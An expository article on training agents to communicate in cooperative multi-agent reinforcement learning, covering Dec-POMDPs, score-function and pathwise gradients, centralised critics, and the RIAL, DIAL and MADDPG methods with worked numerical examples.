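# Learning to communicate through a centralised critic in multi-agent reinforcement learning

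## Agents, messages and a critic used only in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. It receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training shifts its behaviour towards the actions that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where they may compete, cooperate or do some of each. In a cooperative task, all agents receive the same reward, and each usually sees only part of the situation. For example, one warehouse robot can see that an aisle is blocked while another is about to turn into it. A communication channel would help if the first robot could signal that the aisle is blocked and the second could act on the signal.

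Early multi-agent systems relied on message formats that designers fixed in advance, often taken from symbolic logic, according to Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. From 2016 onwards, researchers trained neural networks to produce the messages. These agents start with a channel but no shared code, so they have to learn a protocol, which consists of a rule by which the sender turns what it knows into messages and a matching rule by which the receiver acts on them. One way to train them is with a critic, a network that has information about the whole team and estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates guide the training of the networks that write and read the messages, and the critic is no longer used once training ends.

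### The task and its messages

The usual mathematical model of a cooperative task under partial observation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The definition in Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, has these parts:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states $S$, where a state is the full condition of the environment;
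- for each agent a set of actions $A_i$, so that one choice per agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which returns a single number for the whole team;
- for each agent a set of private observations $\Omega_i$, and a function $O$ that gives their probabilities after each transition;
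- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

At each step, all the agents act at once, the environment moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives its reward. No agent sees the state. Since one observation may contain little information about the state, an agent normally acts on its history $h_i$, the record of its past observations and actions. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and the agents' policies together form the joint policy.

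Such problems are very hard to solve exactly. An agent with two actions and two possible observations that acts five times needs an action for each of 31 observation histories, which gives that agent alone more than two billion deterministic policies. Amato notes that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which means roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods therefore improve a policy step by step until it is good, though not necessarily optimal.

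The plain model has no set of messages, so *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) places it among models without communication. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) adds an alphabet of messages $\Sigma$ and a cost for sending each one, where sending nothing has zero cost. Each agent then has one policy for choosing actions and another for choosing messages, both based on its observations and the messages it has received. In each cycle an agent acts, observes, and then may send a message, which *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes as an additional observation for the other agents. The same paper cites a proof that problems in the extended model reduce to ordinary Dec-POMDPs. The message set is therefore more a notational convenience than a new kind of problem, because sending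 a message is an action that changes what teammates observe.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the cost. Their agents choose an environment action and a communication action at every step, and the second has "no direct impact on the environment or reward". A message can therefore earn something only through what a receiver does with it. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, write the receiver's policy in a form that makes the dependence plain:

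$$\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, m_{-i}),$$

where $m_{-i}$ stands for the messages from everyone except agent $i$. If the channel is unreliable, the model needs one more piece. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) gives each link between two agents a status of 1 when a message gets through properly and 0 when it does not.

### Return, actor and critic

The team's objective is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

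$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi$ is the average return from a given situation if the agents follow policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi$ is the average return if they first take a particular action there and then follow $\pi$. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* that such functions are needed because an action can bring a high immediate reward but a poor return in the long run.

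An actor-critic method keeps a network for each job. The actor is the policy, a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that chooses the agent's actions. The critic is a second network, $\hat{Q}$, that approximates $Q^\pi$. To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step and computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}'),$$

the reward that arrived plus the critic's discounted estimate for the following step. It then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between $y$ and the earlier estimate $\hat{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$. Many algorithms draw the recorded steps at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and compute the target with a slower-moving copy of the critic so that it does not shift at every update.

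### Two gradients

Training uses the critic's estimates to update the actor's parameters. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of the policy with parameters $\theta$. The update needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the return fastest. There are two common ways to estimate this gradient. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) compares them for a single agent in state $x$.

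The score-function gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q^\pi(x,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \,\big].$$

The actor samples an action, the critic assigns it a value $Q$, and the update changes the action's probability in proportion to $Q$. The logarithm comes from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the derivative of an average into an average that can be estimated from samples. The update doesn't differentiate the critic, so it would work equally well if $Q$ came from a lookup table or from the rewards themselves, and the action can be a choice among discrete symbols.

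The pathwise gradient does differentiate the critic. For a deterministic actor $a = \mu_\theta(x)$ it is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_a \hat{Q}(x,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(x)}\; \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(x) \,\big].$$

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, and the second is the derivative of the action with respect to the parameters. The update multiplies them, following the chain rule. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) made this update standard for deep networks with continuous actions, with the DDPG algorithm. A stochastic actor can also use it if the randomness enters as a separate noise input, $a = \mu_\theta(x, \varepsilon)$.

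Suppose the actor draws $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta = 0$ and variance 1, and the critic's estimate is $-(a-3)^2$. The true gradient is 6, so the mean should go up. If the draw is $a = 0.5$, the pathwise estimate is the critic's slope at that point, $-2(0.5 - 3) = 5$. The score-function estimate multiplies the critic's value, $-6.25$, by the derivative of the log-probability, which is 0.5 here. The result is $-3.125$, which would move the mean down. Over many draws both estimates average 6, but the variance of a single estimate is 4 for the pathwise gradient and 222 for the score-function gradient. Subtracting a constant baseline from the critic's value, here its average of $-10$, reduces the score-function variance to 82 without changing the average estimate.

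This ranking holds for gentle functions like the one above. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), it can reverse when the function becomes sharply peaked, which matters here because a critic changes shape throughout training. The pathwise gradient also depends on the critic's slopes, which can be badly wrong even when its values are nearly right. The updates then have low variance but are wrong. Voelcker and colleagues optimised a two-dimensional test function with the score-function gradient, and with pathwise gradients through the true function, an accurate learned copy and an inaccurate one. All three pathwise runs had much lower variance, but the researchers concluded that the method needs either the true slopes or a strong learned substitute.

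Both formulas apply to messages as well as movements, with $m$ in place of $a$. The pathwise version then needs continuous messages, because the critic has no gradient with respect to a discrete symbol.

### Central training, local execution

With several agents learning at once, each has a further difficulty. Its teammates' policies keep changing, so from where it stands the environment drifts. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, dealt with this by giving the critic everybody's actions. Once those are known, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on which policies produced them. Their score-function gradient for agent $i$ is

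$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N) \,\big],$$

where $o_i$ is the agent's own observation and $\mathbf{x}$ is, at its simplest, the observations of all the agents. They also derive a pathwise version, which differentiates $Q_i$ with respect to $a_i$ and carries the result back through that agent's actor. In both versions the team's information affects the update and never becomes an input to the actor, which still takes only $o_i$. The algorithm can therefore discard the critic after training without disturbing the actors. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the condition, critics may use central information as long as the policies do not rely on it.

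The critic is centralised only in the information it receives. As Amato stresses, it estimates the return of the agents' separate policies, not that of a hypothetical controller with all the information.

This arrangement is an instance of centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s, in which one derives a solution for the whole team and then gives each member its part, and adds that nobody seems to have defined the idea formally. It also covers methods that learn a joint value function that splits into one piece per agent, with each agent acting on its own piece. Both approaches use a training phase, typically in a simulator, that provides information the agents will lack later.

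"Decentralised" has two meanings in this literature. In Amato's account, each agent acts only on its own history, and needing no communication during execution is an advantage. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues likewise describe the classical setting as one without communication at execution. Foerster and colleagues call execution decentralised if the agents communicate only through the limited channel that the task provides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, allows for both meanings by saying that an agent may use its local observation "and possibly allowed communication". Research on learned messages needs the second meaning, because under the first, agents couldn't send each other messages during execution.

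Under the second meaning, an agent in the field still cannot consult the critic, the full state or a teammate's observations unless they arrive as messages. Some methods called communication do not meet this standard. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe designs with a proxy, a central node that manages the exchange of messages but takes no part in the task. If the proxy stays in place after training, every agent needs a perfect connection to it, which may be realistic in a warehouse but is much less so for a fleet of drones.

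### What "without labels" means

In supervised learning, each training input comes with its correct output. For communication, that would mean a table pairing every situation with its correct message. Here nobody provides such a table, and often no single table would be the correct one. For example, three symbols can stand for three colours in six one-to-one codes, all equally good as long as the sender and receiver use the same one.

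The only feedback is the reward, and no one annotates the messages. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls this kind of feedback evaluative. It does not indicate which alternative was right, so the learner must try alternatives and compare their evaluations. The reward also reflects everything that led up to it, so a poor one may result from the message, the receiver's response, or a move several steps earlier. The critic is trained with a squared-error loss, as in much supervised learning, but its targets come from rewards and its own later estimates.

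Some related methods do not rely on reward alone to shape the messages. Wittner describes language-grounded communication, in which an extra supervised signal brings the messages closer to natural language so that people can read them. The method of Pina and colleagues is a borderline case. It adds a second loss that favours messages which help a network predict the agents' next observations, but nobody supplies the correct messages.

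### Two tasks

Lowe and colleagues introduced a task called "cooperative communication", now known as the speaker-listener task. The environment is a plane with three landmarks of different colours, one of which is the target in each episode. The speaker observes the target's colour and can send a message at every step, but it cannot move. The listener can move but cannot speak. It observes the landmarks' positions relative to itself and receives the speaker's messages, which are its only information about which landmark to approach. The reward depends on the listener's distance from the target. Lowe and colleagues' critic-based method learned the task, while several standard single-agent methods failed.

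The Farama foundation maintains the current version. Its documentation, *Simple Speaker Listener*, lists three input numbers and three possible outputs for the speaker, and eleven inputs and five actions for the listener. The listener's inputs are its own velocity (two numbers), the relative positions of the three landmarks (six) and the message (three). None of these encodes colour, so the listener apparently has to tell the landmarks apart by their fixed order in the list. The software also offers a continuous setting, where the message is three real numbers between 0 and 1 instead of one symbol out of three. In training, a pathwise gradient can be computed directly through the message only in the continuous setting.

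The number game strips the problem down until it fits on one line. It lasts a single step. A sender sees a number $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and sends $m = w s$. The receiver sees only $m$ and answers $a = v m$. Both earn

$$r = -(a - s)^2,$$

so the team does best when the receiver's answer equals the number that only the sender saw. The sender's whole policy is the parameter $w$ and the receiver's is $v$. Substituting gives $a = v w s$, and since $s^2 = 1$ for either value of $s$, the expected reward is

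$$J(v, w) = -(vw - 1)^2.$$

The maximum is zero, and the team reaches it whenever $vw = 1$. For example, the sender can transmit the number unchanged ($w = v = 1$), or it can send the number's negative and the receiver can flip the sign back ($w = v = -1$).

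## Why trial and error on messages stalls, and what a gradient adds

Untrained agents in the number game still have to learn parameters with $vw = 1$. Suppose both parameters are zero, so the sender transmits 0 whatever it sees and the receiver answers 0 whatever arrives. The expected reward is then $-1$. If only one agent changes its parameter, the reward stays at $-1$, because the receiver still answers 0, either because its own parameter is zero or because every message is 0. The reward rises only if both parameters move away from zero with the same sign.

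### The joint discovery problem

Foerster and colleagues describe the same difficulty for protocols in general. If the receiver misinterprets a useful message or doesn't act on it, the sender learns to avoid that message. The receiver has no reason to heed messages that don't yet carry information. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) call this a joint exploration problem. They describe an equilibrium where the sender produces random symbols and the receiver acts the same way whatever it receives, so neither gains by changing alone.

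This equilibrium is fragile in the number game, because any slight regularity on one side gives the other something to learn from. With $w = 0.1$, for example, the receiver already gains a little by making $v$ positive. But Eccles and colleagues point out that the equilibrium can be stable in tasks where one course of action is clearly best without communication. Suppose a receiver has two actions, and the first is right 70% of the time. A weakly informative message might shift that figure to 75% or 65%. The first action is still better in both cases, so the receiver does best to keep ignoring the message, and the sender gains nothing by making it slightly more informative. Many algorithms also add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, which pushes the sender back towards random symbols.

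Lowe and colleagues saw such a stall in the speaker-listener task. With standard methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. After 25,000 episodes, listeners trained with five such methods reached the target in 14% to 32% of episodes. Picking one of the three landmarks at random would do about as well as the best of them. The researchers suspect that the training signal is inconsistent, because the speaker is penalised for sending the right symbol if the listener then moves the wrong way. Standard policy-gradient methods could learn when the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step.

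### More agents, fewer useful samples

A small theorem in the same paper, Proposition 1, concerns how the training signal weakens as a team grows. Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 if they all choose 1 and nothing otherwise. The score-function estimate from a single round is proportional to the reward, so it is zero unless every agent happens to choose 1. Hence

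$$P\big(\langle \hat{\nabla} J, \nabla J \rangle > 0\big) = 0.5^N,$$

where $\hat{\nabla} J$ is the estimate from one round and $\nabla J$ is the true gradient. A positive inner product means that a small step along the estimate raises the expected return. With two agents, one round in four is useful. With ten, it is one in 1,024. The remaining rounds don't mislead the agents, because their estimate is simply zero, but the useful signal becomes very rare. The ratio of the estimate's average to its standard deviation falls from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten.

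The formal proposition assumes that any unanimous choice is rewarded, whether all zeros or all ones, but its proof covers only the all-ones case. When both choices are rewarded, the true gradient at the starting point is zero because the contributions from the two solutions cancel, and the inequality never holds.

This game has no messages, but a sender and a receiver face a similar problem when they must hit on matching halves of a protocol. A centralised critic could not help in this game, although Lowe and colleagues suggest that such a critic helps by removing uncertainty about what the other agents did. A perfect critic that receives all the actions outputs exactly the reward, so the score-function estimate would be the same.

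### RIAL and DIAL

In 2016, Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training messages. Both use Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but in these experiments it chose at random 5% of the time.

Reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, treats the message as one more action. Each agent's network has one set of outputs for environment actions and another for messages, and the agent picks the best of each separately. It learns the value of a message from the rewards that follow, as it does for environment actions. Gradients stay inside each agent's network, and every agent treats the others as part of its environment. RIAL had to be trained without a replay buffer, because experience gathered with a teammate's old policy soon becomes misleading.

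Differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, connects the networks during training. The sender's network outputs a real-valued message, which passes through a noisy unit (after training, this unit rounds it to bits) and becomes an input to the receiver's network. An update then works as follows:

1. The receiver's network estimates $Q(o, m, a)$, the return of its chosen action $a$ given its observation $o$ and the message $m$.
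2. The algorithm computes the error $\delta = y - Q(o, m, a)$, with a target $y$ like the one used to train a critic.
3. It differentiates $\delta^2$ with respect to the receiver's parameters, as in ordinary Q-learning, and also with respect to $m$.
4. It carries the second derivative back into the sender's network, where the chain rule gives the update for the sender's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial \delta^2}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \delta^2}{\partial m}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

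If the receiver's next message depends on $m$, the algorithm also adds the errors further down that chain, so an error several steps later can still correct an early message. DIAL gives the sender a direction of change for every component of its message, whereas RIAL gives it only a single number for the message it sent.

The idea of training messages with a teammate's gradient comes from DIAL, but DIAL does not learn through a centralised critic. It has no separate critic, and each agent's Q-network chooses its actions and stays in use after training. Only the training is centralised, which lets derivatives pass from one agent's network into another's. These derivatives are the slope of the receiver's prediction error, so the update makes the receiver's estimates more accurate rather than directly raising an estimated return, as the pathwise gradient of an actor-critic method does.

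### A game in which the rewards cancel

An appendix to the 2016 paper explains the difference with a two-agent game. Agent 1 sees a random digit $s_1$ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees the message and its own random digit $s_2$, and chooses an action $a_2$. With each of these equal to 0 or 1, the reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a_2},$$

which is $+1$ if the sum is even and $-1$ if it is odd. Agent 2 needs to know $s_1$ to choose well. Agent 1 can solve the game by sending $s_1$ unchanged, as long as agent 2 then picks the action that makes the sum even.

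Suppose no protocol exists yet and agent 2 acts at random. Its digit and action then form four equally likely combinations. The last three columns of the table are for DIAL and assume that agent 2's estimates depend slightly on the message, with $Q = k\, m\, (-1)^{s_2 + a_2}$ for some small positive $k$.

| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | Reward if $s_1 = 0$ | Reward if $s_1 = 1$ | Slope $\partial Q / \partial m$ | Reward × slope if $s_1 = 0$ | Reward × slope if $s_1 = 1$ |
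|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | $+k$ | $+k$ | $-k$ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | $-k$ | $+k$ | $-k$ |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | $-k$ | $+k$ | $-k$ |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | $+k$ | $+k$ | $-k$ |

Under RIAL, agent 1 learns from the rewards alone. They average zero for either digit, whichever message it sends, so its value estimates are also zero and its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta Q(s_1, m)] = Q(s_1, m) - \mathbb{E}[r] = 0 - 0.$$

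Individual rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ still change the estimates, but on average they don't favour either message. This may remain true even if agent 2 responds to the message. If agent 2 copied the message as its action, for example, agent 1's average reward would still be zero, because $s_2$ would reverse the outcome half the time.

Under DIAL, the expected gradient of the error with respect to agent 1's parameters is, up to a constant factor,

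$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s_2, m, a_2) - r\big)\, \frac{\partial Q(s_2, m, a_2)}{\partial m}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

The gradient now multiplies each reward by a slope that depends on agent 2's own digit and action. The message starts at $m = 0$, where the estimates are zero, so reducing the error moves the message in the direction of reward times slope. That product is $+k$ in every row for $s_1 = 0$ and $-k$ in every row for $s_1 = 1$. The message therefore rises for one digit and falls for the other, and so begins to encode $s_1$.

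The terms may or may not cancel. If the slope were $k$ in all four rows, the products would average zero, just as the rewards do. If agent 2's network ignored the message, every slope would be zero and agent 1 would get no gradient. Agent 2's network must therefore already respond to the message, in a way that varies suitably with what agent 2 sees and does. Random initial weights normally provide a little of this. The same condition applies in the number game, where the gradient for the sender's parameter is $2v(1 - vw)$, which is zero when $v = 0$. If $v$ starts small but nonzero, its sign decides which code the agents learn.

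So the gradient makes joint discovery easier but does not remove the problem. RIAL's sender can learn only if the receiver's actions depend on the message, whereas in DIAL it is enough for the receiver's estimates to depend on it. This difference is smaller in practice than in the table, because when the receiver takes the action with the highest estimate, even a slight change in the estimates may change its action.

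Similar cancellation can occur in larger tasks. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) shows that scoring messages by action values averaged over the receiver's situations can erase the distinctions that matter to the receiver. If the same fact calls for a left turn in one situation and a right turn in another, its average effect may be zero. DIAL avoids this because the receiver's error depends on the receiver's observation. The paper's own method lost 83% of its gain from communication when the receiver's situation was removed from its training target.

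### The switch riddle and the digit game

The main experiments in the 2016 paper tested both methods with and without shared parameters. With sharing, all agents use copies of one network, which takes the agent's number as an input so that agents can still behave differently. They also tested agents that shared a network but could not communicate.

One task comes from a riddle about prisoners and a light switch. Each day, one randomly chosen prisoner enters a room, sees whether the switch is on or off, and may change it. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has been in the room, which earns the team 1 if true and $-1$ if false. The switch is a one-bit message that only the next visitor can read. Episodes last at most six days with three prisoners and ten with four. The four-prisoner version has $4^{354288}$ possible joint policies.

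With three agents, RIAL and DIAL both learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing, and clearly beat the no-communication baseline. DIAL with sharing was the fastest, and sharing sped up both methods. With four agents, DIAL with sharing was again the best, while RIAL without sharing failed to beat the baseline. DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with sharing, so neither the gradient nor sharing alone accounts for the best result. Sharing probably helps because one network learns both to write and to read messages, whereas separate networks must arrive at the same code independently.

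In the multi-step digit game, each of two agents sees an image of a handwritten digit and has to name the other agent's digit. They exchange one bit per step and guess on the fifth step, earning 0.5 for each correct guess. Four bits arrive before the guess, just enough to distinguish ten digits. No reward arrives before the final step, so a learner that relies on trial and error has to work out which of several earlier bits caused a wrong guess. RIAL failed to learn the task. DIAL reached optimal performance, but only when the agents shared parameters.

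In another digit game with rewards structured like those in the two-agent example, RIAL fluctuated around poor protocols and DIAL again did much better.

### Labelling the actions but not the messages

Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019), in *CESMA*, reduce the guesswork by supervising the receiver. They train a central expert that receives all the agents' observations and controls the whole team. The separate agents then practise on their own, and the expert labels each situation they meet with the correct physical actions. It provides no labels for messages, since a controller with all the information doesn't need to communicate with itself. The algorithm calculates the error between the receiver's action and the expert's label, then sends the derivative of that error back through the message to the sender. DIAL uses the same route, but with a Q-learning error instead of a supervised one.

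With reward alone, a failure could come from either the message or the receiver's response. The expert's labels remove this "double ambiguity", as Lin and colleagues call it. In the speaker-listener task, the agents learned almost immediately once the expert was ready. The researchers also tried using expert labels for the actions and ordinary reinforcement learning for the messages, but this hybrid did not work well in preliminary tests. Knowing the receiver's correct action apparently helps much less if the sender still has to find its messages by trial and error. The full method needs an expert that can already solve the task, which is far more supervision than a team reward.

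### Messages as discrete actions since 2025

Researchers still report the problems that RIAL had. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar et al., 2025) says that treating messages as discrete actions suits digital channels but makes learning inefficient and often leads to inferior policies.

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), for example, two agents on a grid had to occupy two different goals while seeing only nearby cells. In one version, the agents sent a single bit per step, sampled like any other action and trained from the shared reward. They succeeded in 30.8% of episodes on a 10 × 10 grid and 12.2% on a 15 × 15 grid, against 0% for agents without a channel. With more symbols or more bits per step, the agents mostly failed to learn at all. The method also failed when each agent could see only its teammate's goal, a task that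 is impossible without messages. Communication may explain little of even the modest success, since replacing every message with a constant on a smaller grid lowered success only from 31.9% to 30.3%.

A second version built its messages from a short simulated plan and succeeded in 99.9% and 96.5% of episodes on the two larger grids. Hill and colleagues trained those messages from reward too, so the result is not evidence for passing gradients between agents. The messages were also larger, with eight symbols of eight options each, or 24 bits compared with one bit in the first version.

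In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) fixed the message size at two bits. In their hardest task, two simulated robot arms move a shared bar, and the target is hidden from one of them. A hand-written sender achieved a success rate of 0.936 over 25 runs. A learned sender using a DIAL-style channel reached 0.562, statistically no better than the 0.494 of a silent team. The learned sender reached 0.857 when it started with a receiver already trained on the hand-written code. Two bits were therefore enough, and the agents could learn and keep a working protocol when the receiver already responded to messages. How much the trained receiver helped is less certain, because these runs also inherited trained movements and had twice as much training in total.

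The same experiments complicate the 2016 ranking. On the arm task, RIAL reached 0.691 and beat the baseline with no communication, while the DIAL-style channel did not beat it. RIAL also scored slightly higher (0.998 against 0.983) on an easier task in which a flying observer directs a ground vehicle. In a smaller test of 11 runs, a centralised critic also did not close the gap to the hand-written sender.

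## Treating the message as an action that the critic scores

DIAL obtains its gradient by connecting the sender's network to the receiver's. Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which Lowe and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the two networks separate. It treats a message as another action and feeds it to a centralised critic, which estimates the return that will follow. The slope of this estimate with respect to the message gives the direction in which the sender should change the message.

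In PettingZoo, a commonly used Farama library that includes the speaker-listener task, an agent's message is all or part of its action, and the environment delivers it through the receivers' observations (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*).

### One round of training

Each agent $i$ has its own actor $\mu_i$, its own critic $Q_i$ and a slow-moving copy of each, $\mu_i'$ and $Q_i'$. Separate critics let the agents have different rewards, which competitive tasks need. For purely cooperative tasks, Amato simplifies the algorithm to a single shared critic. Training repeats these steps:

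1. Each agent computes an action from its own observation and adds random noise for exploration. The speaker's action is a message.
2. The environment returns rewards and new observations. The algorithm stores the whole team's step in the replay buffer: the observations $\mathbf{x}$, the actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the rewards and the next observations $\mathbf{x}'$.
3. After every 100 new steps, the algorithm draws a random batch of 1,024 from the buffer.
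4. For each step in the batch, it computes what every agent's slow actor would do next, $a_k' = \mu_k'(o_k')$, and forms the target
$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N').$$
5. It adjusts the critic to shrink the average of $\big(y - Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big)^2$. This is the temporal-difference loss, so called because it compares estimates made one step apart.
6. It replaces agent $i$'s stored action with the one its current actor would choose, and updates the actor along
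$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial \theta_i}\right], \qquad a_i = \mu_i(o_i),$$
where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions.
7. It moves the slow copies 1% of the way towards the current networks.

In step 6, the teammates' actions still come from the buffer and may differ greatly from what the teammates would do now. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020) therefore used a later variant that takes them from the teammates' current policies.

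Step 4 needs access to every agent's policy. Lowe and colleagues consider this a mild requirement in simulation, and they also let agents learn approximate models of each other's policies instead. On the speaker-listener task, this version had the same success rate as the one using the true policies, even though the speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate. Maisonhaute and colleagues attribute the requirement to the way MADDPG builds its critic. COMA, another algorithm with a centralised critic, does not need this access.

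### How the critic learns what a message does

For a sender whose action is a message $m$, the update in step 6 is the product of two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The derivative of the critic's score with respect to the message comes from the critic's network, and the derivative of the message with respect to the sender's parameters comes from the sender's network. Neither involves the channel or the receiver, so the channel can be a radio link or simulation code that has no derivatives. Lowe and colleagues required their method to work without a differentiable channel because earlier methods usually needed one. The sender's output must still be continuous, so for discrete symbols they used Gumbel-Softmax, a continuous substitute for drawing a symbol at random.

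However, the critic has to learn from experience how receivers react, whereas DIAL gets this from the receiver's weights. In the particle environment that contains the speaker-listener task, the reaction is also delayed, because a message sent at step $t$ appears in the listener's observation at step $t+1$. Neither the listener's action nor the reward at step $t$ can depend on the message, so its whole value has to reach the critic through the second term of the target, $\gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{a}')$.

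The critic can learn this in two stages. Its inputs include the target colour, which the speaker observes, and the listener's position and movement, so it can first learn which movements lead to a good return, even if the messages are still meaningless. The critic's training target for a message then depends on the listener's response, because the listener's slow actor computes $a'$ from an observation that contains the message. If the response is a good movement, the critic's estimate for the message rises.

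The number game shows the result with actual numbers. Suppose the receiver answers one step after the message, and leave out the discount. The critic for the sending step takes $s$ and $m$, and once it is accurate it equals

$$Q(s, m) = -(vm - s)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial m} = 2v(s - vm).$$

With $w = v = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the message is 0.5 and the answer is 0.25. The slope is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.75$. Since $m = ws$, the derivative of the message with respect to $w$ is $s = 1$, so the sender's gradient is also 0.75. For $s = -1$, the slope and the derivative both change sign, so their product is still 0.75. This matches the true gradient of the expected reward, $2v(1 - vw)$.

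The critic can find this slope without differentiating the receiver, but only if the messages vary. If the sender always sent 0.5 for $s = 1$, the critic would learn only that this message earns $-0.5625$. Exploration noise adds nearby messages. A message of 0.3 earns $-0.7225$ and a message of 0.7 earns $-0.4225$, so the reward rises by 0.30 over a distance of 0.4, which gives the slope of 0.75.

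The delay matters here. If the receiver answered within the same step and the critic also took the answer $a$ as an input, an accurate critic would be $-(a - s)^2$. This doesn't depend on $m$, so the sender would get no gradient unless the gradient also passed through the receiver's actor.

### Accurate values, unreliable slopes

Pathwise updates are vulnerable to wrong slopes because training fits the critic's values, while the actor follows the critic's slope (*How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, 2020). *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) points out that the temporal-difference loss doesn't directly constrain the slope. It illustrates this with a single-agent task where the action is a number between $-1$ and 1, and only actions in a narrow band around 0.5 earn a reward. The trained critic varied irregularly across the range of actions, and its slopes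 were noisy.

A message can create a similar problem if the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose the receiver in the number game answers $+1$ to any positive message and $-1$ to any negative one. For $s = 1$, every positive message earns 0 and every negative one earns $-4$. The true slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so it doesn't show a sender on the wrong side which way to change its message. A neural network normally smooths the jump into a ramp, which may help the sender, but the ramp's width depends on the network and its training data.

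Na and Lee's remedy does not differentiate the critic. It compares the critic's values at randomly perturbed actions:

$$\nabla_a Q_\sigma(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{Q(a + \sigma z)\, z}{\sigma}\right],$$

where $z$ is standard normal noise, $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation, and $Q_\sigma$ is the average of $Q$ over the perturbed actions. This average has a slope even where $Q$ jumps. They also build the perturbation into the critic's training target. The method stayed competitive with DDPG on standard control tasks and did better on most versions with coarse, stepped rewards. The experiments involved single agents without messages, so the benefit for communication is still a conjecture.

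### A critic that lags behind the receiver

The critic's estimate for a message is only valid for a particular receiver. Return to the number game with $w = v = 0.5$, where an accurate critic gives the sender a gradient of 0.75. Suppose the receiver then changes to $v = -0.5$ while the critic stays the same. The true gradient is now

$$2v(1 - vw) = 2 \times (-0.5) \times (1 + 0.25) = -1.25,$$

but the critic still gives $+0.75$. With a step size of 0.1, the sender moves from $w = 0.5$ to 0.575 and the expected reward falls from $-1.56$ to $-1.66$. A step along the true gradient would have raised it to $-1.41$.

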